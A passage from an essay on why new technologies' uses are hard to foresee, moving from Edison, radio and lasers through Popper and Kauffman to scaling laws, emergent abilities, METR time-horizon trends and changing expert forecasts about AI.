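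The shortest times in the table are for AI models. One reason is that a user can try a new prompt in seconds, while the saloon experiment needed a machine, a battery and a supply of cylinders. But the comparison exaggerates the difference. GPT-3 is less than ten years old, so the table can't yet include any discovery about it that takes ten years. The times also measure different things. Edison's machine could reproduce sound from the start, and people spent the 12 years improving it and finding out who would pay to listen.

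### Primitive beginnings and missing partners

The economist Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), asked why people misjudge inventions even after somebody has shown that they work. He thought that the first successful launch raised new questions, especially economic ones, whereas the earlier economist Joseph Schumpeter had written as if it settled the big questions and left only "mere imitators" to follow. Surveys suggested that companies spent about 80% of their research and development money on improving existing products.

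New technologies usually start out primitive. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes. If each tube had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on a given day, ENIAC would have gotten through a day without a tube failure only about 17% of the time. Before 1950, the common view was that a few computers could meet the whole world's needs, and Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. Rosenberg thinks Watson may have been nearly right about machines like ENIAC. People who held this view overlooked how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

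Experts can make the same mistake about a purely technical question. According to figures Rosenberg cites second-hand, a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 1940 that a gas turbine for aircraft would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while existing engines weighed slightly over one. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the estimate was nearly 40 times too high. Engineers rarely build such a machine from nothing in a year, so some of the knowledge the committee lacked probably already existed in Britain.

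The Audion fits this explanation best, because gas in the early tubes limited what anyone could do with them. Tinfoil limited the phonograph in a similar way, although Edison expected to overcome its faults. But the thalidomide that doctors prescribed for leprosy was the same molecule its makers had sold as a sedative, and GPT-3's weights did not change when users discovered that they could have it write out its steps. Primitive first versions help to explain why people miss capabilities that come from later improvement, but not why they overlook capabilities that were already there.

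A particular use of an invention may also be impossible or worthless without a second, complementary invention. Rosenberg's example is the laser, which Bell Labs' patent department at first refused to patent because light waves had never been important in communications. Optical fibre existed in the early 1960s, but it could not yet carry telephone calls, so the lawyers would have had to foresee better fibre to see the laser's value to a telephone company. As late as 1981, a book on the telecommunications industry that Rosenberg calls excellent did not discuss fibre optics. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, installed in 1988, could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best transatlantic cable in 1966.

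A technology may also need a new way of working before people can benefit fully from it. In 1910, three decades after the first commercial dynamos, only 25% of American factories used electric power, and the share took another 20 years to reach 75%. Owners often had to redesign the whole building to benefit from electric motors, and many waited until the old one wore out.

Among the seven cases, the phonograph lacked a reliable way to copy recordings, which held back sales to homes. Sildenafil's makers lacked knowledge of nitric oxide's role. By contrast, network mail already had its complements, mailboxes and people who checked them, so one programmer could supply the rest with a small change. AlphaFold 2's users weren't waiting for a missing complement either.

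### Supplements to old technologies and needs nobody had named

People often think of a new technology as a supplement to an old one. Guglielmo Marconi, whom Rosenberg credits with inventing radio, expected it to carry private messages where wires could not go, such as between ships. In 1915 the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company thought the wireless telephone would mainly extend the wired system to inaccessible places. When somebody first proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons. In the 1830s and 1840s people had expected railways to carry traffic to the canals.

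Edison made a similar assumption in July 1877, when he planned to use recordings to help copyists write down messages. De Forest's patents described the tube with a grid as a better detector for existing radio sets. ARPA saw its network as a way to reach computers it had already bought. These plans were sensible, because a supplement to something popular already has customers. Ships needed radio and ARPANET users shared computers, but the builders were wrong to assume that the first market would remain the main one.

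This explanation fits GPT-3 less well, because its builders were trying to replace many specialised models with a general one. They expected it to do many things but were still surprised by some of what it could do.

A device may also work before anyone has identified a need for it. Marconi understood radio, but David Sarnoff, later the head of the radio company RCA, imagined it bringing music and news into every home. Sony already had batteries, magnetic tape and earphones when Akio Morita saw that people might want to listen to music while walking. Skill with the technology does not guarantee this kind of insight. In 1956 the computer pioneer Howard Aiken wrote that he would be amazed if the same basic design suited both solving differential equations and preparing department-store bills.

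Needs that nobody had named played a part in the saloon phonograph and in the ARPANET managers' enthusiasm for email, but they had little to do with the newer AI cases. People already wanted correct sums, protein structures and ways to break into other people's computers. They didn't know that a particular model could provide them.

Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal, though it covers many of the most important inventions of the twentieth century. In a comment published with Rosenberg's paper, the economist Luc Soete objected that historians may notice certain technologies because their effects were unexpected. Soete also doubted that all fields are equally uncertain. Drug research involves much trial and error, while chip designers had long followed a fairly steady path towards smaller parts.

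Both objections apply to the seven cases. Only the count of 83 drugs avoids the first objection, and its coders judged that more than half of those drugs never acquired a functionally new use. Rosenberg's reasons are therefore more useful for explaining a bad forecast than for estimating how often forecasts will be bad.

### Popper and future knowledge

A forecaster with more information and imagination could overcome some of these obstacles, but the philosopher Karl Popper argued that one limit would remain however good the forecaster was. He was arguing against "historicism", the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course, as Marx had claimed to do. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out the argument from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The core of the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

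1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of history.

McDonough shows how the conclusion follows from the premises with the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to cause mass starvation but could not have known how much people would later learn about growing food. Popper went on to conclude that no theory of history could resemble theoretical physics. The same reasoning seems to apply to technology. If the uses of an invention depend on what people will learn, and nobody can predict that, then nobody can predict the uses.

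McDonough illustrates the first premise with the discovery of antibiotics, which changed history enormously and in a way nobody could have foreseen. The premise is true of technology in general, but it matters more for some uses than for others, because some depend much more on such discoveries. Sildenafil's side effect looked promising only because of new findings in biology, while the saloon phonograph needed only a coin mechanism and a manager willing to try it.

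To support the second premise, Popper reasoned that we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted it was not a proof. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he later published a formal argument that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the simple version is true only by definition, because it takes "future knowledge" to mean what we don't know yet. That doesn't show that any particular discovery is beyond us now. Similarly, a teacher can't prove that a student will fail some questions by pointing out that nobody knows the answers they don't know. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably keep changing history, but as a reasonable guess from experience rather than a matter of logic.

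People can also predict a discovery without knowing how to make it. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television but did not know how to build one. Edison could predict in 1878 that people would listen to a recorded opera singer, even though he did not have a good enough recording process.

Popper's formal argument is also limited as a guide to what a particular company can foresee, because it concerns a predictor's own future results, and another group may already know what the company has yet to learn. DeepMind did not know that AlphaFold 2 could predict complexes, but Minkyung Baek had already used a similar trick on a similar model. Others may have been able to tell builders much of what surprises them.

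Popper allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, as in economics. He excluded predictions only to the extent that new knowledge could affect the outcome. For a new technology, this allows a forecast such as "if the price halves, more offices will buy it", but counts against any claim to know all its uses.

### Kauffman and the uses of a screwdriver

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, argues that such a list is impossible. He and two mathematicians first developed the argument about evolution. In physics, researchers can describe everything a system could do before they work out what it will do. The edges of a billiard table, for example, fix all the positions the balls can occupy. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that evolution has no such fixed set of possibilities,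 because a part of an organism can always turn out to have a new function.

Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, illustrates this with a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a can of paint or wedge a door. Somebody can tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, extend the claim to technology, using three premises:

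- The number of uses is indefinite.
- The uses have no natural order, as whole numbers do.
- Nobody can deduce a new use from the uses already known.

They conclude that no procedure can list all the uses in advance.

The first premise is persuasive because an object's uses depend on what else exists. As Kauffman and Roli point out, nobody could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection in 1265. A complete list of a screwdriver's uses would therefore require a complete list of future inventions. This generalizes Rosenberg's point about complementary technologies.

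The second premise supports less than it may seem to, because someone can list a collection that has no meaningful order. A computer could print every possible sentence of up to 50 words in alphabetical order, and the printout would include a description of almost any use that someone could explain briefly. In reply to a related objection, Kauffman and Roli say that the words for future uses do not exist yet, but people could usually describe a new use in existing words, though at greater length.

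The main problem with the printout is that nobody could tell which sentences described things that worked and were worth doing. Kauffman and Roli mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which holds every possible book of a certain length. Owning that library would not make anyone well informed, because almost all of its books are gibberish.

Language models have the same problem. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. A short program could generate them all, but no one could run more than a tiny fraction of them, and someone would still have to recognise a useful answer.

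The third premise is true, but people usually infer a new use from an object's properties, not from its existing uses. You can work out that an engine block will crack coconuts because it is hard and heavy and has corners, even though you can't deduce this from its use as a paperweight. Similarly, Harold Arnold inferred that the Audion could become a telephone amplifier from his understanding of how electrons behave in a vacuum, not from its use as a detector.

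Kauffman and Roli also draw a much stronger conclusion, that mathematics based on set theory cannot model how new uses emerge. In set theory, two sets are the same if they have the same members, and we cannot prove whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses. But mathematicians often reason about sets whose members they cannot fully identify. For example, the computer programs that eventually stop form a set, even though no general procedure can decide which programs those are. Kauffman and Roli would answer that the programs, unlike future uses, are already definite.

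*Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) describes possible uses with sets, treating each use as a relation between an actor, an object and a context, all with stated properties. This approach can describe what a child could do with a cake pan in a garden today. It does not settle the dispute, because Kauffman and Roli accept models of a given moment and reject only models of what will emerge over time.

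### Whether forecasts in outline survive

Kauffman and Roli considered the objection that a forecast could be approximate. They answered that a probability requires a list of possible outcomes. A forecaster has no such list and so could not estimate even the likely error. The forecast would be at best a guess, though possibly an informed one. According to the published reviews of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, a referee asked whether the obstacle lay in our knowledge or in the world itself, and Kauffman and Roli answered that it lay in the world.

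That answer is convincing when a forecaster has to say which of all possible uses will appear, but a forecaster can also choose a question with fewer outcomes. "Will doctors find at least one new use for this drug within 15 years?" has two possible answers, and the forecaster can start from the rate for past drugs without listing the diseases this one might treat. Similarly, one can estimate the chance that a model will pass a particular test next year without listing everything else it might do.

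Such estimates can still fail if the new drug or model differs from earlier ones in some important way. Kauffman and Roli are right that past rates cannot fully measure that risk, which is a reason for wide margins of error. Insurers and engineers also work with rates that may change.

Forecasters can also rule things out. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who commented on Rosenberg's paper, compared technology to evolution, where biologists cannot predict the next species but can say that a 300-pound insect would not survive. Mokyr thought this narrowed the possibilities without amounting to a prediction, but a narrower range is still useful to a builder deciding what to test. Popper's and Kauffman's arguments are compatible with forecasts about a named task, a rate or a limit, but they make it unreasonable to treat a list of expected uses as complete.

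### Why it matters when a technology becomes usable

Knowledge about possible uses is scattered among people who may never meet. In *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, Bresnahan (2010) distinguishes a firm's technical knowledge of what it can make from its "entrepreneurial knowledge" of what other firms need or could invent. The second kind is often scarce. Even a frank conversation may not help, because an office manager can't say much about how useful a machine would be if neither the manager nor the builder can picture it.

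Once an early version is on sale, customers can see what is possible and experiment with it, and engineers can see what customers buy. Both groups can learn what to try next even if that version is far from ideal.

Bresnahan expresses an inventor's expected profit as VλK − r. V is the value of the invention, λ is the share of that value the inventor can keep, K is the inventor's estimate of the probability that the value will materialise, and r is the cost of research. Suppose V is $100 million, λ is 30% and r is $10 million. An inventor who is certain of the demand expects a profit of $20 million. One who sees only a 20% chance of it expects to lose $4 million and will probably not start. If somebody else then sells a related product and the estimate rises to 50%, the inventor expects a profit of $5 million from the same invention and now has a reason to build it.

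Wider use also helps by increasing the number of trials. As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose that a technology has a hidden use and that each trial has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing it. The chance that n independent trials all miss it is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of finding it is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Trials | Chance of finding the use |
|---|---|
| 1,000, by the builders | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
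| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000, by users | 99.995% |

The builders have about a one in ten chance of finding the use, while the users are almost certain to find it. If the technology had 20 such uses, the builders would find about two on average. Even careful and competent builders could miss most of what their invention can do.

The result depends on the trials being different. If 100,000 users repeat the same 1,000 experiments 100 times each, and the outcome is always the same, they do no better than the builders. So it helps if users have unusual problems. A person playing a text adventure may ask a language model for things that wouldn't occur to someone testing it for work.

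Somebody also has to notice the result and report it. If only one in 100 successful users tells anyone, the chance that a given trial leads to a public discovery falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and 100,000 trials have only about a 9.5% chance of producing one. Doctors reduce the chance of public discovery when they find a new use for a drug and tell only their own patients.

Builders can compensate for their small numbers by choosing better experiments. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) contrasts Charles Goodyear's trial-and-error attempts to improve rubber with the development of a new way to make sulphuric acid. Chemists understood the acid process well enough to predict many results on paper, so they had to try far fewer alternatives. In the toy calculation, if theory raised the chance of success per trial to one in 500, the builders would have about an 86% chance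 of at least one success in 1,000 trials. A correct theory can therefore make up for having far fewer people experimenting, but a wrong one can mislead builders, as De Forest's theory of the Audion probably misled him.

### Five routes to discovery

The discoveries in the seven cases came about in five ways: by accident, by measurement, through the builders' own use, through outside users, and by planned search. Several combined two of these. Pfizer discovered sildenafil's effect by accident, for example, and then measured it in later trials.

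Accidents matter most when nobody has imagined the function. Andriani and Kaminska's *Exploring the dynamics of novelty production through exaptation* (2020) examines eight discoveries based on coal tar, a by-product of heating coal. About half of the radically new technologies among them began when someone noticed an unexpected effect, and the others began with a known need or a scientific theory. Eight discoveries from one material cannot establish a general rate, but they show that accidents can start even major technologies.

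An observer can use an accidental discovery before understanding it. Andriani and Kaminska give the example of X-rays, which became a technology within months of two chance observations, while the radiation was still so mysterious that its discoverer called it X. But the effect has to be strong enough to notice, and the observer has to care about it.

Measurement can reveal weaker effects and show how reliable they are, but it covers only what people choose to test. It is therefore most useful once someone has a reason to suspect a capability. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-3's multiplication by asking only for answers, so it missed the benefit of written steps. Armstrong's measurements of the Audion likewise did more to explain feedback than to reveal it.

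Builders who use their own technology every day can find a use and improve it in the same week, as the ARPANET's programmers did with mail. They also try the technology on real problems, which a formal test may lack. But they are few, they resemble one another, and they know how the technology is supposed to work, so they may miss uses that they would never need themselves.

Outside users made the discoveries that builders were least able to make. Louis Glass knew what people in a San Francisco saloon would pay for, and doctors had patients whom standard drugs had not helped. Outside users could experiment without first persuading the makers because they already had access to the technology. Glass ran a local phonograph company, the doctors could prescribe approved drugs for other conditions, and Yoshitaka Moriwaki had AlphaFold 2's code and weights. AI Dungeon's players had far less access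 to GPT-3, but they could type whatever they liked.

A planned search begins with a list of possible capabilities. Andriani and Kaminska point out that people can deliberately search, by analogy, for a function that is new to an artefact but familiar elsewhere, though not for one that is new to the world. Most of the capabilities in the seven cases were new only to the technology. People already solved mazes, wrote Python and worked through sums in steps, and other devices already generated radio currents, so someone could have listed each of these capabilities beforehand. This suggests that planned searches could find more unanticipated capabilities than Kauffman's argument might lead one to expect.

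AI may help lengthen such lists. *CreativityBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find new purposes for tools, includes instructions for generating six uses for each part of an object, one ordinary and five for different levels of emergency, and for describing when each use would fail. The instructions exclude uses too rare to be practical, which keeps the list sensible but could leave out unexpected uses like the fish spear.

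For AI models, running a longer list of tasks may be easier than thinking of the tasks and judging the results. The Veo 3 researchers began with 62 tasks and made 12 attempts at each. At the same rate, 1,000 tasks would take 12,000 videos, about two-thirds of the number they generated for the whole study.

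## What can be forecast about a new technology

A forecast about a new technology can concern its performance (how well it does something measurable), its date, its uses or its effects. Suppose somebody predicts that a new battery will store twice as much energy per kilogram as today's best, that it will go on sale by 2032, that airlines will use it for short flights, and that fewer people will take trains as a result. Any of these predictions can be right while the rest are wrong, as when the battery goes on sale by 2032 but is used mainly in ferries.

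Popper's and Kauffman's arguments do not rule out forecasts about a named task or a rate of improvement. Several researchers have checked how many old forecasts came true.

### How past forecasts scored

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) reviewed the list after the deadline in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating fell within the top two grades.

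Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes as their expected hit rate. He reads it this way partly because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and would have bet on some of them at odds of up to five to one, which implies a probability of 83%. They must have considered the first 100 even more likely. If this reading is right, they were far too confident.

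About 80% of their forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to trends that people could already see in 1967, when these technologies were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast, such as its method and its source, affected its accuracy. Only two, method and time range, had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

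This kind of scoring takes a lot of work. In a related project for the U.S. Defense Department, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents but could check only 1,055 of them against later events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

The third study looks far more encouraging. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare made in the 1990s, most of them for 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with an average of 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour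 and vehicles averaged 0.65.

By contrast, Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues counted only 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead as successful, and 14% of longer-range ones. Much of the gap probably comes from different scoring rules. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. For a 1996 forecast about 2020, that means between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti required only that a system exist somewhere in the world by 2020, at least as a tested prototype. They would therefore have counted a weapon that appeared in 2010 as a success, although it would have been too early under Fye and colleagues' rule.

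Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit and dropped statements that were too vague to judge. Their list contains contradictory forecasts. One author expected an aircraft to carry an electromagnetic gun and another expected that no aircraft or ground vehicle would, so one was bound to be right.

A hit rate also means little without knowing how hard the forecasts were. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that anyone can score well by predicting that the world's population will stay above 5 billion. He looked for studies of long-range forecasts that avoided this and similar problems, and found none. Most old forecasts gave no probabilities, and nobody had asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time for comparison. Many were also too vague. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972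 and 1988 does not define "reliable".

All three studies found that some fields are easier to forecast than others, and forecasts about computing did well in each. Fye and colleagues' comparison and Albright's explanation of the 1967 list also give some support to forecasts based on a measured trend. The percentages are a poor guide to how much to trust the next forecast.

### Whether uses are harder to forecast than performance

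None of these three studies compares forecasts of uses with forecasts of performance. The nearest comparison is by Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, who checked predictions Americans made in that period. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Experts in a field did no better than anyone else.

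*Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on reading many old predictions, offers an informal judgement that is consistent with Wise's count. It suggests that past futurists were fairly good at judging what would become feasible, often too optimistic about dates, and poor at predicting long-term social consequences.

The evidence on forecasting uses, as opposed to effects, is mixed. The four best-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list are the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, a long list of applications for lasers, and cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Kahn and Wiener made the last forecast 14 years before the 1981 book on telecommunications that, as Rosenberg noted, still left out fibre optics.

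But these were uses for technologies that already existed in some form, and the wording was broad. The list of laser applications also covered cutting, welding, measuring, lighting and destroying things. Kahn and Wiener also proposed using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, which was among the four worst-rated forecasts.

All these studies score what people predicted and ignore what they failed to predict, a gap that matters most for unanticipated capabilities. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation of their own work. If forecasters in 1995 had listed ten technologies that arrived and missed a hundred others, they would have scored 100%. It is therefore still unclear whether uses are harder to forecast than performance, although Wise's study is reasonable evidence that effects are.

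### Forecasts that came close

Some individual forecasters did very well. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right. In his popular books, Wells foresaw limited-access motorways and the merging of the cities between Boston and Washington into one urban region. The second is an effect, so effects can sometimes be forecast. However, "at least partly right" is a generous standard, and people remember Wells because he did unusually well.

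Atomic energy shows how much a forecast can improve once people understand the mechanism. According to the SF Encyclopedia, a scientist in Robert Cromie's novel *The Crack of Doom* (1895) declares that one grain of matter holds enough energy to lift 100,000 tons nearly two miles. Einstein's formula E = mc², which came ten years later, gives roughly 5.8 trillion joules for a grain (about 65 milligrams), and lifting 100,000 tons two miles takes about 3.2 trillion. Cromie was within a factor of two, but this must have been largely luck, since nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, and his novel gave engineers nothing they could use.

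By the early 1940s, physicists had split uranium and published the result. Robert Heinlein, Lester del Rey and Cleve Cartmill then wrote much more accurate stories about atomic energy than earlier ones, all before the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. They could start from a known reaction and ask what people might do with it. Heinlein also correctly forecast a new use for an old device when he predicted that water beds, originally a nineteenth-century medical invention, would become popular.

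### Scaling laws

AI developers have an unusually good way to forecast one kind of performance. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's average prediction error, or loss, to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The curve has a simple form:

error = A × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the computing power, and A and b are numbers that researchers choose to fit the models they have already trained. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by the same proportion. Suppose that proportion is 15% and a small model has an error of 3.00. A model with ten times the computing power will have an error of 2.55, and one with 100 times will have 2.17. A developer who has trained only those three can calculate that a model with 1,000 times the computing power should reach about 1.84.

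On a chart with logarithmic axes, these points lie on a straight line, which is easy to extend. The line cannot continue forever. People can finish most sentences in more than one way, so even a perfect model would make some errors.

The curve gives the error for a certain amount of computing power, so the date when a model reaches that error depends on when somebody pays for that much. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes between four and five years. A date forecast therefore combines a fairly reliable technical curve with a guess about budgets, chips and electricity.

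A curve can also omit an input that later becomes important. The first scaling laws covered training, but the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 improved partly by doing more computation while answering each question. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, would "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models, according to Kolt and colleagues. Extrapolating from the older models' scores would not have predicted this increase either.

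### The dispute over emergent abilities

Ganguli and co-authors argued in 2022 that even when developers can predict a model's average error, they cannot tell from it which tasks the model will be able to do. The same year, Wei and co-authors published an influential paper about abilities, such as arithmetic and following instructions, that seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in large ones. According to Nolfi's summary, they concluded that if small models show no trace of an ability, nobody can predict from them when larger models will acquire it.

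In 2023 Schaeffer and co-authors replied that the sudden jumps could be a "mirage" created by how researchers score the tests. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is almost right. With a finer score, they argued, researchers would see steady and predictable improvement.

To see how this can happen, suppose a task has ten steps, and a model has to get every step right to pass. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and a mistake at one step does not affect the others, it passes with probability p¹⁰.

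| Success at each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The largest improvement in the success rate per step is from 0.50 to 0.80, but it raises the pass rate by only 11 percentage points, while the much smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 raises it by another 49. Someone who recorded only passes would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. Counting correct steps would have shown progress throughout and made it possible to warn of the jump.

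This explains how gradual learning can look sudden. It does not explain why a model gets better at each step, or how large a model must be to reach 0.95, so it cannot be used to forecast unless somebody has measured the steps. It also assumes that any mistake ruins the task, whereas newer models often correct their own errors. And the leap is real for anyone who needs the whole task done, since a bank transfer with one wrong step out of ten still fails.

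The scoring does not explain every jump either. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites later studies that found sharp improvements even with finer scores. It also describes an experiment by Olsson and co-authors on 34 small language models. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, after processing 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Earlier text in the prompt improved the models' predictions of what came next only a little before this change, and more than twice as much afterwards.

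The change coincided with the formation of "induction heads", pairs of components that copy patterns. If "Percy" was followed by "Spencer" earlier in the text, an induction head finds that place and predicts "Spencer" when "Percy" appears again. One component has to record which word came before which, and the other has to use that record, so neither helps much with this task without the other. The jump is hard to attribute to scoring, because the measure was how much prediction improved, with no pass mark.

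Schaeffer and co-authors were right that a pass-or-fail score can create a jump, but this does not show that all jumps are illusions. Forecasting depends more on whether there are early signs to measure, and these often exist.

Kendiukhov reports that a model's error on its training text predicts its abilities better than its number of parameters does. On a hard task, models may score no better than chance until their error falls far enough, and then improve. This partly connects forecasts of error with forecasts of ability, because a scaling law predicts the error and tests on earlier models suggest which abilities appear at which error. But to find the error at which scores start to improve, researchers still need a model that has passed that point or a score that detects smaller improvements.

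### Measuring tasks by their length

Benchmarks are also of limited use to forecasters because they don't last. Models soon solve nearly all of a test, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores are not comparable. Scores on one test are also a poor guide to scores on the next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone with a chart of speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but not that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

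METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI models, proposed a common scale for comparing them in March 2025. Its researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. The researchers then ran 13 models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model, showing how its success rate fell as the tasks took people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, failed every task that took people more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025).

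Between those models, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR calculated that if this continued, models would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. For 2024 alone, Infobae reported a faster doubling time of three months.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Extending the 2025 figures by 20 months shows how well the earlier trends predicted these results.

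| Basis | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months, as in 2019–2025 | About 7 hours |
| Doubling every three months, as in 2024 | About 100 hours |
| METR's measurement | Up to 27 hours |

Both extensions got the direction right, but one was too low and the other too high, each by a factor of nearly four. They started from the same model and differed only in the years used to estimate the pace. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks, but a forecaster in 2025 would have needed a range at least this wide.

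METR's original forecast for month-long tasks now looks too late. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, it would rise from 27 hours to 167 hours around September 2027. Even at the old pace of doubling every seven months, it would get there by about mid-2028, before the forecast's range begins. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from earlier in 2026, predicted such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing power and could no longer grow so fast. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

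### Test tasks and real work

METR's trend covers tasks that a computer can grade. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between these tasks and ordinary work. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

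The chart does provide some information about performance, since the same models improved enormously at writing software. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives a reason for caution. It finds a clear acceleration on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers can easily use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

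Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. After Naam adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools, models succeeded 80% of the time on real work tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

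Part of that gap comes from how METR times tasks. It times generally skilled people, and a specialist who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. So a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could take METR's testers more than two hours. The remaining factor of three or four is more plausibly due to the messiness of real work.

Forecasts of how a model will be used also depend on the success rate that users need. Suppose a model completes half of all ten-hour tasks and is equally likely to make a mistake that ruins the task in every minute of work. It would then complete 80% of tasks lasting a little over three hours, and 99% of tasks lasting about nine minutes. A programmer who checks every result may be happy to use it for ten-hour tasks, while a hospital that needs 99% reliability may not trust it with anything longer than nine minutes. Real models do not fail so evenly,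 but the example shows how one performance figure can support very different forecasts about use.

### Experts who changed their minds

Expert opinion about AI has moved more erratically than the measurements. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?* describes how experts began to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, sooner after the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Scepticism returned during 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an intelligence explosion. The article argues that AI simply became a bit more useful every month throughout these swings.

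In December 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described himself as moderately bearish about AI progress in the short term. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that if companies were close to building something that learned as people do, they would not need to train models on one skill after another, such as using a web browser or Excel.

On 13 November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, as Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He also expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. A major reason he changed his forecast was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

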